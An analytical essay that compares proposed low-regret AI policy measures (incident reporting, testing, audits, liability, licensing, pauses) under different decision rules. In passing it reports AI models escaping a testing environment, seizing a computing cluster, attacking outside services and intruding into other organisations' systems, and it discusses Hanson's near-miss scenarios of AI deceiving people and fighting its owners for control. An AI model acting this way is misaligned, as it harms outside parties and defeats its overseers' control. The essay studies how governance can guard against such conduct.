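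In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström strongly criticises Bostrom's argument. He objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work helped to found the view that future generations matter enormously. Someone who gives future generations a lot of weight would accept a far longer delay, since 15 years is a tiny part of humanity's possible future. Häggström also argues that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Many would refuse to accept a substantial risk of everyone's death for a chance to live for centuries. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

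Bostrom says openly that he considers only existing people and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, so a government can't use his delays unless it shares his values. He considers people's concern for relatives and suggests that it roughly cancels out, because people care about their parents as well as their children, but this doesn't cover concern for people who aren't yet born. He also acknowledges that better medicine without superintelligence would strengthen the case for waiting, because fewer people would die during the delay.

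These models disagree mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how people learn and what they can undo. Each set of assumptions may be right for a different step. Building a system and testing it privately can teach researchers things that waiting would not, which supports Bostrom's late pause. Releasing a system gradually can reveal harms that no laboratory would find, as Gans argues, provided the harms are survivable and the developer can withdraw the system. Acemoglu and Lensman's caution makes more sense where a mistake would be permanent. Private testing isn't completely safe either, since Anthropic's models got into other organisations' computers during tests.

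### How hard is it to undo a rule?

The US government tested this by accident with its export-control order of 12 June 2026, which covered Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. that Friday. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

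The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards and planned to restore access the next day. This drastic rule and the delay it caused were both easy to undo.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, however, criticised the order as arbitrary and pointed out that it disrupted customers everywhere because it came after the models' release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that such volatility undermines AI safety and governance around the world. Rinehart's essay adds that a regulator's freedom to act later creates uncertainty for companies, many of which would rather have clear rules. A rule that an official can lift in 18 days may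 also be too unpredictable for companies to plan around.

Other American AI rules have been short-lived too. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued its "AI diffusion" rule, which put export controls on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). By May, the Commerce Department had announced that it would rescind the rule, according to the law and policy website Just Security. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes American export controls as swinging from one extreme to the other over five years.

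These examples are weak evidence about laws. The June order was a letter to one company, issued without the public consultation that new regulations normally require. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter relied partly on a power to set interim controls. The department could withdraw the letter as quickly as it had sent it, whereas repealing a statute takes a vote in Congress. But the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban was still in force 50 years later. This shows that Rinehart's worry has some basis, though one case can't show how often rules last that long.

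Government control can also continue after a particular order ends. By early August 2026, the Trump administration had reportedly finalised a framework for the most advanced models, without publishing it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. If that is right, the government removed a specific restriction within three weeks but then supervised the whole industry more closely than before.

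Pauses may also be hard to end. Bostrom warns that a short moratorium could turn into a permanent ban. One possible reason is that the people in charge are usually neither very old nor very ill, so each new group has reasons to prefer waiting. He thinks a permanent ban is most likely under a strict worldwide treaty and least likely when a leading developer slows down unilaterally, since that pause ends when competitors catch up. Even if a pause ends on time, AI could then advance suddenly if chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime.

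Anthropic could withdraw the models in June because it kept their weights on its own servers. If it had published the weights, people could have kept copies, and Commerce could not have recalled them. For the same reason, a rule that delays publication of a model's weights protects more option value than one that delays access to a model on the developer's servers. If the rule turns out to be unnecessary, the developer can still publish the weights later.

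## Which measures have been proposed as low-regret, and on what grounds?

Several groups have listed measures that they think governments can adopt while experts still disagree about the size of the risk. They call these measures "low-regret", "no-regret", "robust" or "win-win", but rarely use the terms as decision theorists do. They usually mean that a measure has little downside if AI turns out to be safe, and they tend to say less about how much it would help if AI turned out to be dangerous.

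### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to hold back from heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI might, within ten years, bring a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and that nobody knows what such "transformative" systems will be able to do or how best to manage them. They also assume that a technology with major military uses will inevitably need some government oversight. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, they argue, so governments can't wait until transformative AI exists to start.

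None of these four grounds relies on an estimate of catastrophic risk, so someone who puts the risk at 0.1% could accept them all. The third is a reply to libertarians who would leave AI to the market. Winter and Bullock point out that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons freely. If some regulation is coming anyway, AI companies are better off with a competent regulator, because an unprepared government may act harshly once it sees a danger. Winter and Bullock also appeal to people who want strict rules today, arguing that they can support these measures and keep campaigning for more.

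Most of the measures would give governments information. Developers would publish their safety policies and send the more sensitive details to the government in confidence. Auditors would later check whether companies' plans were adequate and had been followed. Employees could report serious dangers without losing their jobs, even if their employer had broken no law. Governments would also test models, share findings with allies, set voluntary standards for protecting model weights from theft, and hire many more technical experts.

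Winter and Bullock also want rules that officials can update easily. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying system. A regulator could have changed the definition of a covered model much faster than the legislature could have passed a new bill. For a similar reason, Winter and Bullock oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws before Congress has decided what should replace them. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it probably would not reverse such a ban soon.

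Winter and Bullock say these measures would burden companies only negligibly. Their example is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. It would have required about five companies to send an email every few months, and the companies suggested changes but didn't object to the basic idea. The claim is weaker for audits, which Winter and Bullock admit are "not quite as light-touch". *Radical Optionality* (2026), an announcement from their institute, LawAI, also acknowledges that some safety measures slow innovation and says the strategy is to find the ones that don't.

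#### Is money no object?

The proposal is "radical" because Winter and Bullock think almost no amount of money, effort or political capital is too much for governments to spend on good preparation. They say the spending on a measure would be justified a thousand times over in expectation, even if the measure had a 95% chance of being wasted. This expected-value argument depends on the probability and size of the loss, and it doesn't show that the measure does well across the whole range of estimates.

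The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates advanced models. Suppose AI without a catastrophe is worth only 1% of US GDP a year for ten years, or about $2.9 trillion. If that equals the 100 units in the worked example, ten years of CAISI's budget costs about 0.03 units. Suppose also that the money has a 5% chance of removing a fifth of the risk and is otherwise wasted. The spending is then worthwhile whenever *p* is above about 0.3%. The benefit is about ten times the cost in the example's middle case and about a third of the cost in its low case.

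That makes CAISI's budget low-regret, though not quite no-regret. But a budget a hundred times larger, with the same chance of success, would be worth it only if *p* were above 29%. This calculation is unfavourable to Winter and Bullock's argument because it values a catastrophe at only $29 trillion. With Posner's figure of $600 trillion for human extinction, the threshold would fall to about 1.4%. Most of the measures on their list are cheap enough to defend without the claim that money hardly matters, which assumes either a high risk or an enormous loss.

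It also matters whether the other 95% is only waste or includes harm. If a measure were equally likely to do good or an equal amount of harm, its expected benefit would be zero, however important AI was. Winter and Bullock restrict their argument to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, but their critics dispute that the measures meet this condition.

#### Who holds the hammer?

Giving regulators more capacity could lead them to regulate when they shouldn't. In the worked example, an unnecessary long pause has a regret of 89.1 units in the low case. If a stronger agency raised the chance of such a pause by one percentage point, that would add about 0.9 units to the regret a sceptic expects, 30 times the agency's budget. A sceptic who objects to building capacity is therefore probably more worried about how regulators would use it than about the budget.

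Winter and Bullock take this seriously, but reply that their measures mostly provide information and expertise, which are harder to abuse than powers to give orders, and that elected officials should supervise the agencies. They left out wider emergency powers, partly because of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. According to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to drop contract terms barring domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Winter and Bullock thought the government appeared to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies.

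Two months after their essay, the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's newest models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the White House had recently issued an executive order explicitly barring mandatory licensing. The R Street Institute called the restrictions the same preclearance regime that the order had disclaimed. According to Lawfare, they were the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model.

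This supports both sides to some extent. The administration already had the power it used, so keeping agencies short of experts didn't prevent a harsh intervention, and better-informed officials might have chosen a narrower one. Winter and Bullock rely on Congress and the White House to restrain overzealous agencies, but here the administration itself pushed for the intervention. Bullock (2026) restated the case for optionality in July and conceded that he couldn't promise nobody would abuse new authorities. One reader replied that the Supreme Court had just ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which would make it harder to build an expert staff there.

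#### When should a government use the option?

Preparation reduces the risk of catastrophe only if the government eventually acts on what it learns. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation might no longer be enough if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers were appearing. They suggest rules that take effect when a specified event occurs, but don't say which events. Another reader of Bullock's article called choosing those events the harder problem.

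The earlier comparison between waiting and licensing assumed that a prepared government would always choose the best policy once it learned the true risk. But the government might fail to act, leaving no new rules in place. Even if no catastrophe could happen during the wait, waiting would be better than licensing now only if the chance of this failure was below about 23%. Lobbying, a divided legislature or disagreement about what the evidence means could easily raise the chance above that.

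### Limiting the damage

Narayanan and Kapoor reject catastrophe estimates as a guide to policy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they instead recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They think resilience meets this standard. A resilient society can keep working after a shock because people prepared beforehand to limit the damage.

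They sort resilience measures into four groups and call the first three "no regret". The first group protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press. The second builds the capacity to respond, for example through research funding, transparency requirements and technical expertise in government. The third consists of more direct protections, such as early-warning systems, defences against known AI risks, incident reporting, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.

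Many of these measures would be useful even if AI posed no risk of catastrophe. For instance, restricting access to dangerous pathogens helps against terrorists who don't use AI. Such benefits are a better reason to call a measure no-regret than low cost alone. In the worked example, a side benefit worth 0.8 units would be enough to make light measures no-regret.

The fourth group includes releasing models openly, promoting competition between AI companies and having several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor say these measures would help if AI develops like earlier technologies, but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. This advice is hard to reconcile with their own test, because nobody can recall a model's weights after publication. Being ready to change course therefore helps much less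 with open release than with a reporting rule.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right. For example, researchers know surprisingly little about how criminals use AI. The AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it contains mainly what journalists find interesting. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest paying for research on such questions, telling researchers which kinds of evidence would help policymakers, and considering how each policy affects the supply of evidence. That effect is sometimes mixed. Open models are easier for outsiders to study, but a company that keeps its model private can more easily monitor how people use it.

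#### Why not limit who has the technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most "nonproliferation" policies, which limit how many people or countries have powerful AI. Their examples include export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful AI, and bans on publishing model weights. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of building them keeps falling, so restrictions would have to become increasingly severe to keep working.

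They also think the consequences are severe when these policies fail. If only a few companies may offer powerful models, thousands of applications will rely on the same ones and share their weaknesses, much as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers running Windows. And a government that relies on keeping dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them may neglect the defences it will need when someone steals a model's weights. Restrictions can also weaken defenders. Chatham House notes that the June order against Anthropic cut off cyber defenders at the government's international partners.

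But a temporary barrier can still be useful. If it delays an attacker by a year, the government can spend that year improving its defences. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that restrictions divert attention from those defences, and they may be right, but a government could restrict access and improve its defences at the same time. Their argument is stronger against restrictions that make defence harder than against those that only add some delay.

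Some critics also think Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about the technology. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will make arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant. People who expect this could still accept the first three groups of measures, but would have little reason to think them sufficient. For example, patching software faster helps against human hackers with AI tools, but it might not do much against an AI system that finds new weaknesses faster than anyone can fix the old ones.

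#### Shields for code and for people

The most concrete plans for resilience come from the Institute for Progress. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of the institute's August 2026 report by Fist, Khan and colleagues, suggests using AI to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software and to translate old code into a safer programming language. To defend against biological attacks, it recommends requiring companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders, spending $80 million a year on an early-warning system for new pathogens, and stockpiling respirators.

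Fist and colleagues think better defences would also reduce the need for restrictions. They write that if important software had been secure at the start of 2026, the release of Anthropic's Fable model might not have prompted the government to intervene. This gives people who dislike regulation a good reason to pay for resilience. People who fear AI also have a reason to pay for it, because Fist and colleagues expect Chinese organisations to have models with similar hacking abilities by the end of 2026, whatever the United States does with its own models.

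Narayanan and Kapoor think that automatic detection of software flaws tends to favour defenders. Fist and colleagues are less confident about defence. They describe cybersecurity as a continuing contest, and think that AI helps biological attackers more than defenders, because the main thing attackers lack is knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories and equipment, which take longer to build. Both groups support stronger defences, but if Fist and colleagues are right about biology, those defences may leave much of the danger in place.

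In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could survive being second to build AGI. They worry that countries will race to build AGI because they expect the first to get it to dominate the rest. The reasoning is similar to that of the Cold War, when neither superpower had to fire first if it knew that enough of its own missiles would survive an attack. They present the strategy as a way to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it.

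This could make races less dangerous by reducing the reward for going first. In Tan's model, though, the incentive to race disappeared only when the runner-up received nearly half the prize, and merely surviving in second place is worth much less than that. Frelinger and Mueller also focus mainly on conflict between states. Being able to withstand a rival's AI does little to protect a country that loses control of its own.

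### Buying time and creating new options

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems build better ones. The Institute for Progress responded with 23 recommendations. It isn't sure that slowing such research would do more good than harm, so it looked for measures that would be useful either way.

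It set five criteria. A measure should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should cost little, or bring other benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous. It shouldn't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and it shouldn't create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. The last criterion incorporates the objection to Winter and Bullock.

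Six of the recommendations concern verification technology, which would let rival countries check how each other's AI chips are being used without learning each other's secrets. Fist and colleagues say that no such technology is mature and that barely 50 people worldwide work on it, even by some optimistic counts. They fear that without it, an agreement to slow only the most dangerous research could turn into a general pause. They want the government and AI companies to set up prize competitions in which teams try to break mock agreements without being caught.

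Unlike ordinary preparation, this could add a policy that doesn't exist yet. Suppose a verified slowdown in the worked example cost 40 units and removed 80% of the risk. It would score 0 in the high case, 20 units better than the pause. If the government will learn the true case before choosing, that option is worth 6.7 units when the three cases are equally likely, and 0.2 units to the optimist who gives the high case a 1% chance. Even the optimist should then pay up to 0.02 units for a one-in-ten chance of developing it. At the valuation used for CAISI's budget, that is almost $600 million, which could fund many prizes.

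The Institute for Progress also counts tighter export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment as low-regret, its most direct conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's list. Fist and colleagues say the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and its models are about eight months ahead. Tighter controls, better protection against theft and other measures might extend that lead to over two years, which would give the United States more time to manage the risks.

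Their own figures show how hard the controls are to enforce. They estimate that the American advantage in *producing* AI computing power is 50 to 100 times, but it shrinks to tenfold because Chinese companies buy approved chips, smuggle others, order chips from foreign factories through intermediaries, or rent them through cloud services. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably cite this as evidence that restrictions leak, but the remaining gap suggests that restrictions aren't useless.

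A longer lead reduces the risk only if the country that has it uses the extra time to be careful rather than to move faster. Whether chip controls are low-regret therefore depends less on an estimate of catastrophic risk than on a judgement about what American companies and officials would do with a lead. The controls are also meant to slow the spread of AI in China, which is hard to reconcile with the second criterion unless that criterion applies only to the spread of AI elsewhere.

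### Charging for near misses

The economist Robin Hanson is less worried about AI than many people, but he doesn't want policy to depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, including his own. His Overcoming Bias blog post *Foom Liability* considers "foom", a scenario in which an AI improves itself extremely quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson looks for a rule that would bring large benefits if the risk of foom is high and do little harm if it is low.

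Ordinary liability can't deter a disaster that leaves nobody alive to sue. Hanson argues that such a specific disaster should have many near misses. For example, an AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape but lack the ability to do much damage. If companies had to pay heavily for near misses, they would take care to avoid them, which should also make the worst case less likely.

He would make the liability strict, so that a company would have to pay even if it had been careful. The law already treats dynamite and pet tigers this way, because it is hard to say how much care is enough. Companies would also have to buy insurance to show that they could pay. The damages would be

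$$D = (M + H) \times F^N,$$

where *H* is the harm to the victims, *M* is a fixed amount above zero and *F* is a multiplier greater than one. *N* is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. They are that the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had negligent supervision, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole other people's property.

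Hanson does not specify values for *M* and *F*. Suppose *M* is $1 million, *F* is 3, and an AI system does $2 million of damage to another company.

| Conditions that contributed to the harm | Damages |
|---|---|
| None | $3 million |
| Two (agent, wide range of tasks) | $27 million |
| Five (also deception, negligent supervision, theft) | $729 million |
| All eight | $19.7 billion |

With insurance, the cost would vary with the risk. If insurers thought a company had a one in 100,000 chance each year of causing the $729 million case, covering it would cost about $7,000 a year before overheads. If they thought the chance was 1%, it would cost about $7 million. A sceptic should therefore expect the rule to be cheap, and a worried person should expect it to discourage the riskiest projects. This is the rule's most attractive feature, although it relies on insurers to estimate the risk, and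 they have little data.

The rule would have some cost even if foom were impossible. Many commercial AI agents already act on their own across a wide range of tasks, so the company would owe nine times as much for an everyday accident if both features contributed to it. A smaller multiplier would reduce this problem but weaken the penalty for near misses. With *F* at 1.5, the company would owe only 2.25 times as much for the everyday accident, but damages when all eight conditions applied would fall from $19.7 billion to $77 million.

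No realistic multiplier could make companies bear the full cost of the risk they create. If there were 20 near misses for every extinction, and extinction cost $600 trillion (Posner's figure), companies would have to pay $30 trillion for each near miss, about a year of US GDP. With a thousand near misses for every extinction, they would still have to pay $600 billion for each. Insurers couldn't cover claims of this size, and a reader of Hanson's post doubted that they would stay solvent in very strange futures. The rule could still encourage companies to take much more care than they do now.

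People would also argue about how to apply the formula. The Institute for Progress describes how several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted testing environment in July, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. Those models were clearly agents with a wide range of tasks. Lawyers could dispute whether the models had also deceived people, stolen property, fought their owners for control or been negligently supervised. With *F* at 3, the answers to those four questions could change the damages by a factor of 81.

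Companies might also respond by searching less hard for near misses. Anthropic found its models' intrusions into other organisations' systems by searching its own records, and under Hanson's rule each discovery could have brought a large bill. The extra charge for negligent supervision discourages companies from searching less, but only if someone discovers the negligence.

The rule also relies on near misses being common and visible, and an AI that waited to act until it was strong enough to win might never cause one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to predict that AI will kill everyone, said he could see the rule helping if countries enforced it worldwide. Worldwide enforcement is a demanding condition, but few proposals interest both him and Hanson.

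### What appears on more than one list?

The three longest lists overlap considerably, even though Narayanan and Kapoor expect a very different future from the one the Institute for Progress worries about.

| Measure | Winter and Bullock | Narayanan and Kapoor | Institute for Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency from developers | yes | yes | yes |
| Incident reporting | yes | yes | yes |
| Whistleblower protection | yes | yes | yes |
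| More technical expertise in government | yes | yes | yes |
| International cooperation | yes | yes | yes |
| Defences against cyber and biological attacks | not listed | yes | yes |
| Protecting model weights from theft | yes | not listed | yes |
| Tighter chip export controls | not listed | opposed | yes |
| Open model releases | not listed | yes, cautiously | not listed |

The five measures on all three lists mostly help people find out what is happening and respond to it. None directly stops a company from building a dangerous system, which is probably a large part of why people with such different expectations can agree on them. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent studies would be, because the writers draw on the same policy debate and all wanted proposals that opponents could accept.

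Whether these measures work could depend on their details. California and New York already have transparency laws for the largest AI developers, but the Institute for Progress says neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose July's incident. California's extra whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job involves managing catastrophic risks, according to Winter and Bullock, so an engineer who noticed a danger by chance might not qualify.

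Others use "no-regret" for steps that make sense whichever national strategy a country chooses. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, set out six possible strategies for AI and finish with several no-regret steps that could be the foundation of a comprehensive one. Because they consider productivity, growth and national power as well as safety, a step can meet their standard without helping to prevent a catastrophe. Their approach still overlaps somewhat with the other lists. RAND's *AI and Global Power* (2026) includes public-sector competence in AI among the steps that Mazarr recommends in later work.

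### Do experts expect such measures to work?

From January to February 2025, RAND researchers asked 24 American experts in AI technology and policy about 11 categories of legal and policy measures. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the others' responses. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) report in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* that the experts weren't very optimistic about any category. The experts rated most categories as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and by the third round they had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most.

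The two most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising included mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. These findings broadly support the cheap, information-gathering measures that recur in the lists, but not the audits that Winter and Bullock want as a next step. They also suggest that reducing the damages for companies that report their own near misses could make Hanson's rule less likely to encourage secrecy.

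The experts thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years, and Romanosky and colleagues suggest concentrating on measures that don't depend on it. California's and New York's laws fit that advice. RAND also draws on the history of civil defence to list ways individuals, companies, states and local governments could contribute to resilience.

A panel of 24 people can't measure how well a policy works, and these experts gave their answers before most of the AI incidents and government interventions of 2026. But their doubts bear on the assumption, seldom defended in low-regret proposals, that light measures remove a worthwhile share of the risk. If the light measures in the worked example removed only 2% of the risk instead of 20%, they would be worth having only when *p* was above 5%, not 0.5%. They would still lose less than one unit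 in the middle case, so they could count as low-regret, but a government that adopted only these measures would face almost the same danger as before.

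## Which measures pass under each decision rule, and which depend on the risk estimate?

The worked example treats light measures as one package that costs 1 unit and removes a fifth of the risk. But governments choose measures one at a time, and the measures differ in cost and in how they can go wrong. Five questions help to compare ten common proposals: what does society lose if the risk is low, what does it gain if the risk is high, what information does the measure yield, can a government undo it, and how could it backfire?

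We convert dollar costs into units at the rate used earlier for CAISI's budget, which sets the 100 units that AI is worth equal to $2.9 trillion, so one unit is $29 billion. A programme costing $100 million a year for ten years therefore costs 0.034 units. Without new rules, the expected loss from catastrophe is 1 unit in the low case and 30 in the middle case, so the programme pays for itself if it removes 3.4% of the risk in the low case or about 0.1% in the middle case.

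### Measures that a government can add to any policy

*Incident reporting* has a low estimated cost to the state. In August 2025, California's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that to handle reports and enforce a draft of SB 53, the state's AI transparency law (California Assembly Committee on Appropriations, *SB 53*, 2025). In a later summary from the California Legislature (2025), the state's emergency office collects the reports, so the final cost may differ. How much regulators learn from the reports depends on what counts as an incident. SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face breach because it defines critical incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation (Goyal, Cen and Ho, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026). Lawmakers can widen or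 repeal such a rule, but in the meantime a lack of reports could falsely reassure people.

Reporting also takes companies' time. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule, which officials expected to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. At $101 an hour, the rate California's economists used for lawyers, that is about $500,000 a year in total. Trade groups called the officials' estimate far too low, and one executive put the cost at up to $815,500 per company, or about $12 million for 15.

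*Government testing capacity* costs more. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI, which the government has since renamed, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. DSIT, the British technology ministry, plans to give the institute £60 million a year until 2029/30. The US administration asked for $28 million for fiscal 2027, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would authorise $20 million a year, which its sponsor called insufficient. He proposed an amendment to raise this to $100 million, then withdrew it. Testing can backfire if politics distorts the results. ABC News reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that a White House office recently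 asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Some people think this arrangement could bring the centre more money, while critics fear that officials will soften the centre's findings.

*Public safety research* is also cheap compared with the industry. Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, $55 million for AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, including CAISI's $10 million, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). A British fund described in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* has £5 million and offers grants of up to £200,000. The possible gain is large, since raising a test's accuracy from 80% to 90% was worth almost 6 units, or about $170 billion, to the undecided government in the worked example. Research could backfire if the same results made AI more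 capable.

*Independent audits* vary widely in depth, and their rating here is a judgement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. It recommends the first, which matches current best practice, as a baseline for leading AI systems, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on what the company tells them. An audit at the highest level could rule out serious deception, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet. Findings can also become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. A company that passes a shallow audit may get more trust than it deserves.

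The rating for *securing model weights* is a judgement, made without a cost figure. Even if the risk of catastrophe is low, the measure has an obvious commercial benefit because it protects something very valuable from theft. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of a leading training programme in the hundreds of millions of dollars, with projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. If the risk is high, security keeps dangerous models from people who would misuse them, but it does little if a developer loses control of its own model. Tight security could also keep out researchers who would have found a problem, but a developer can relax it later, while a theft cannot be reversed.

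*Defences against cyber and biological attack* are the most expensive of these measures. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the Trump administration proposed a fiscal 2027 cut of $707 million to the federal cybersecurity agency, which already had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025. The Institute for Progress wants $80 million a year for early warning of new pathogens. Both kinds of defence also work against attackers who don't use AI. They yield some information about attacks, and a government can cut their budgets later. Tools for finding software flaws could also help attackers.

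*Liability or insurance* is hard to price in advance because its cost should rise with the risk, as it would under Hanson's charge for near misses. Its rating is therefore also a judgement. Premiums would show how risky insurers think each company is. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide which AI risks insurers may exclude and to require AI companies that sell to the state to carry explicit cover. Companies might hide near misses, as they might under Hanson's charge.

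The next table shows, for each of these costs, the share of the risk that the spending would have to remove to pay for itself. The audit cost of $5 million a year for each of eight companies is an invented figure. SB 53's rules for large developers cover about five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*

| Spending | Cost per year | Break-even share, low case | Break-even share, middle case |
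|---|---|---|---|
| State handling of incident reports | $2 million | 0.07% | 0.002% |
| Reports from 15 companies, highest estimate | $12 million | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Audits of eight companies (invented cost) | $40 million | 1.4% | 0.05% |
| NIST's AI research and measurement | $55 million | 1.9% | 0.06% |
| Early warning of new pathogens | $80 million | 2.8% | 0.09% |
| Testing centre at $100 million | $100 million | 3.4% | 0.1% |
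| Reversing the proposed cybersecurity cut | $707 million | 24% | 0.8% |

Without the cybersecurity money, the measures cost about $290 million a year, or 0.1 units over ten years. If they removed a fifth of the risk, they would be worth their cost in all three cases, making them a no-regret package. Adding the cybersecurity money raises the total to 0.34 units. The larger package would be worthwhile only if *p* were above 0.17%, unless the government also counted the benefits of stopping ordinary hackers. Most of these costs come from published figures, but the price of audits and the one-fifth reduction in risk are guesses.

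### Licensing, a long pause and a bar on new rules

*Licensing* costs 20 units in the worked example, or $580 billion at the same valuation. That figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If licensing cost 5 units and still removed 60% of the risk, it would beat light measures whenever *p* was above 1%, which includes the middle case. Licence applications would also give regulators information about new systems. The main dangers are that a less careful rival goes first, that large companies use the rules to keep out small ones, and that nobody repeals the system if it proves unnecessary.

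A *long pause* is again assumed to cost 90 units, or about $2.6 trillion. It could give researchers time to learn how to make AI safe, but they might learn little without newer systems to study. Rivals might also ignore the pause, and AI could advance suddenly when it ended.

A *bar on new rules* has the same payoffs as having no new rules, and it also prevents the government from acting on anything it learns. One would expect a bar to make sense when the risk is low, but the difficulty of repealing rules isn't enough by itself to justify one. Under a bar, the undecided government does about 62 units worse than it would if it could learn the true case and choose well. Even if it were certain to impose a needless permanent pause in the low case, that mistake would lower its payoff by only about 30 units on average.

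The optimist, who gives the low case a 95% chance, has a better reason to want a bar. She expects to lose only 2 units from it, so she should favour it if she thinks the chance of the government mistakenly imposing permanent licensing in the low case is above about 11%. The threshold for a mistaken permanent pause is 2.4%. The case for a bar therefore requires both a low risk estimate and a government that is fairly likely to make a lasting mistake.

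### How the ten measures compare

A government can add any of the first seven measures to whatever else it does, so the table compares adopting each one with leaving it out. A measure passes expected value if it is worth its cost at pooled risk estimates of both 2% and 11%. It passes maximin if it improves the outcome in the high case. It passes minimax regret if the government could waste less by adopting it in the low case than it could lose by leaving it out in the high case. It passes robust decision-making if it loses no more than 20 units at any risk between 0% and 30%. The last two columns show whether the measure produces evidence that could change a decision and whether it leaves later choices open.

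The other three are alternatives to one another, so the table shows when each beats all the other policies in the worked example. The percentages refer to the pooled risk estimate under expected value, while under maximin and minimax regret they refer to the highest estimate the government takes seriously.

| Measure | Expected value | Maximin | Minimax regret | Robust decision-making | Value of information | Option value |
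|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | yes | yes | yes | yes | if near misses count | yes |
| Testing capacity | yes | yes | yes | yes | if the tests are accurate | yes |
| Safety research | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Independent audits (judgement) | probably | probably | probably | yes | if auditors get enough access | yes |
| Cyber and biological defences | yes | yes | yes | yes | a little | yes |
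| Weight security (judgement) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Liability or insurance (judgement) | probably | probably | probably | probably | some | mostly |
| Licensing | 4.75% to 23.3% | 4.75% to 23.3% | 9.6% to 53% | yes, barely | some | if repeal is likely |
| Long pause | above 23.3% | above 23.3% | above 53% | no | some | if it can end |
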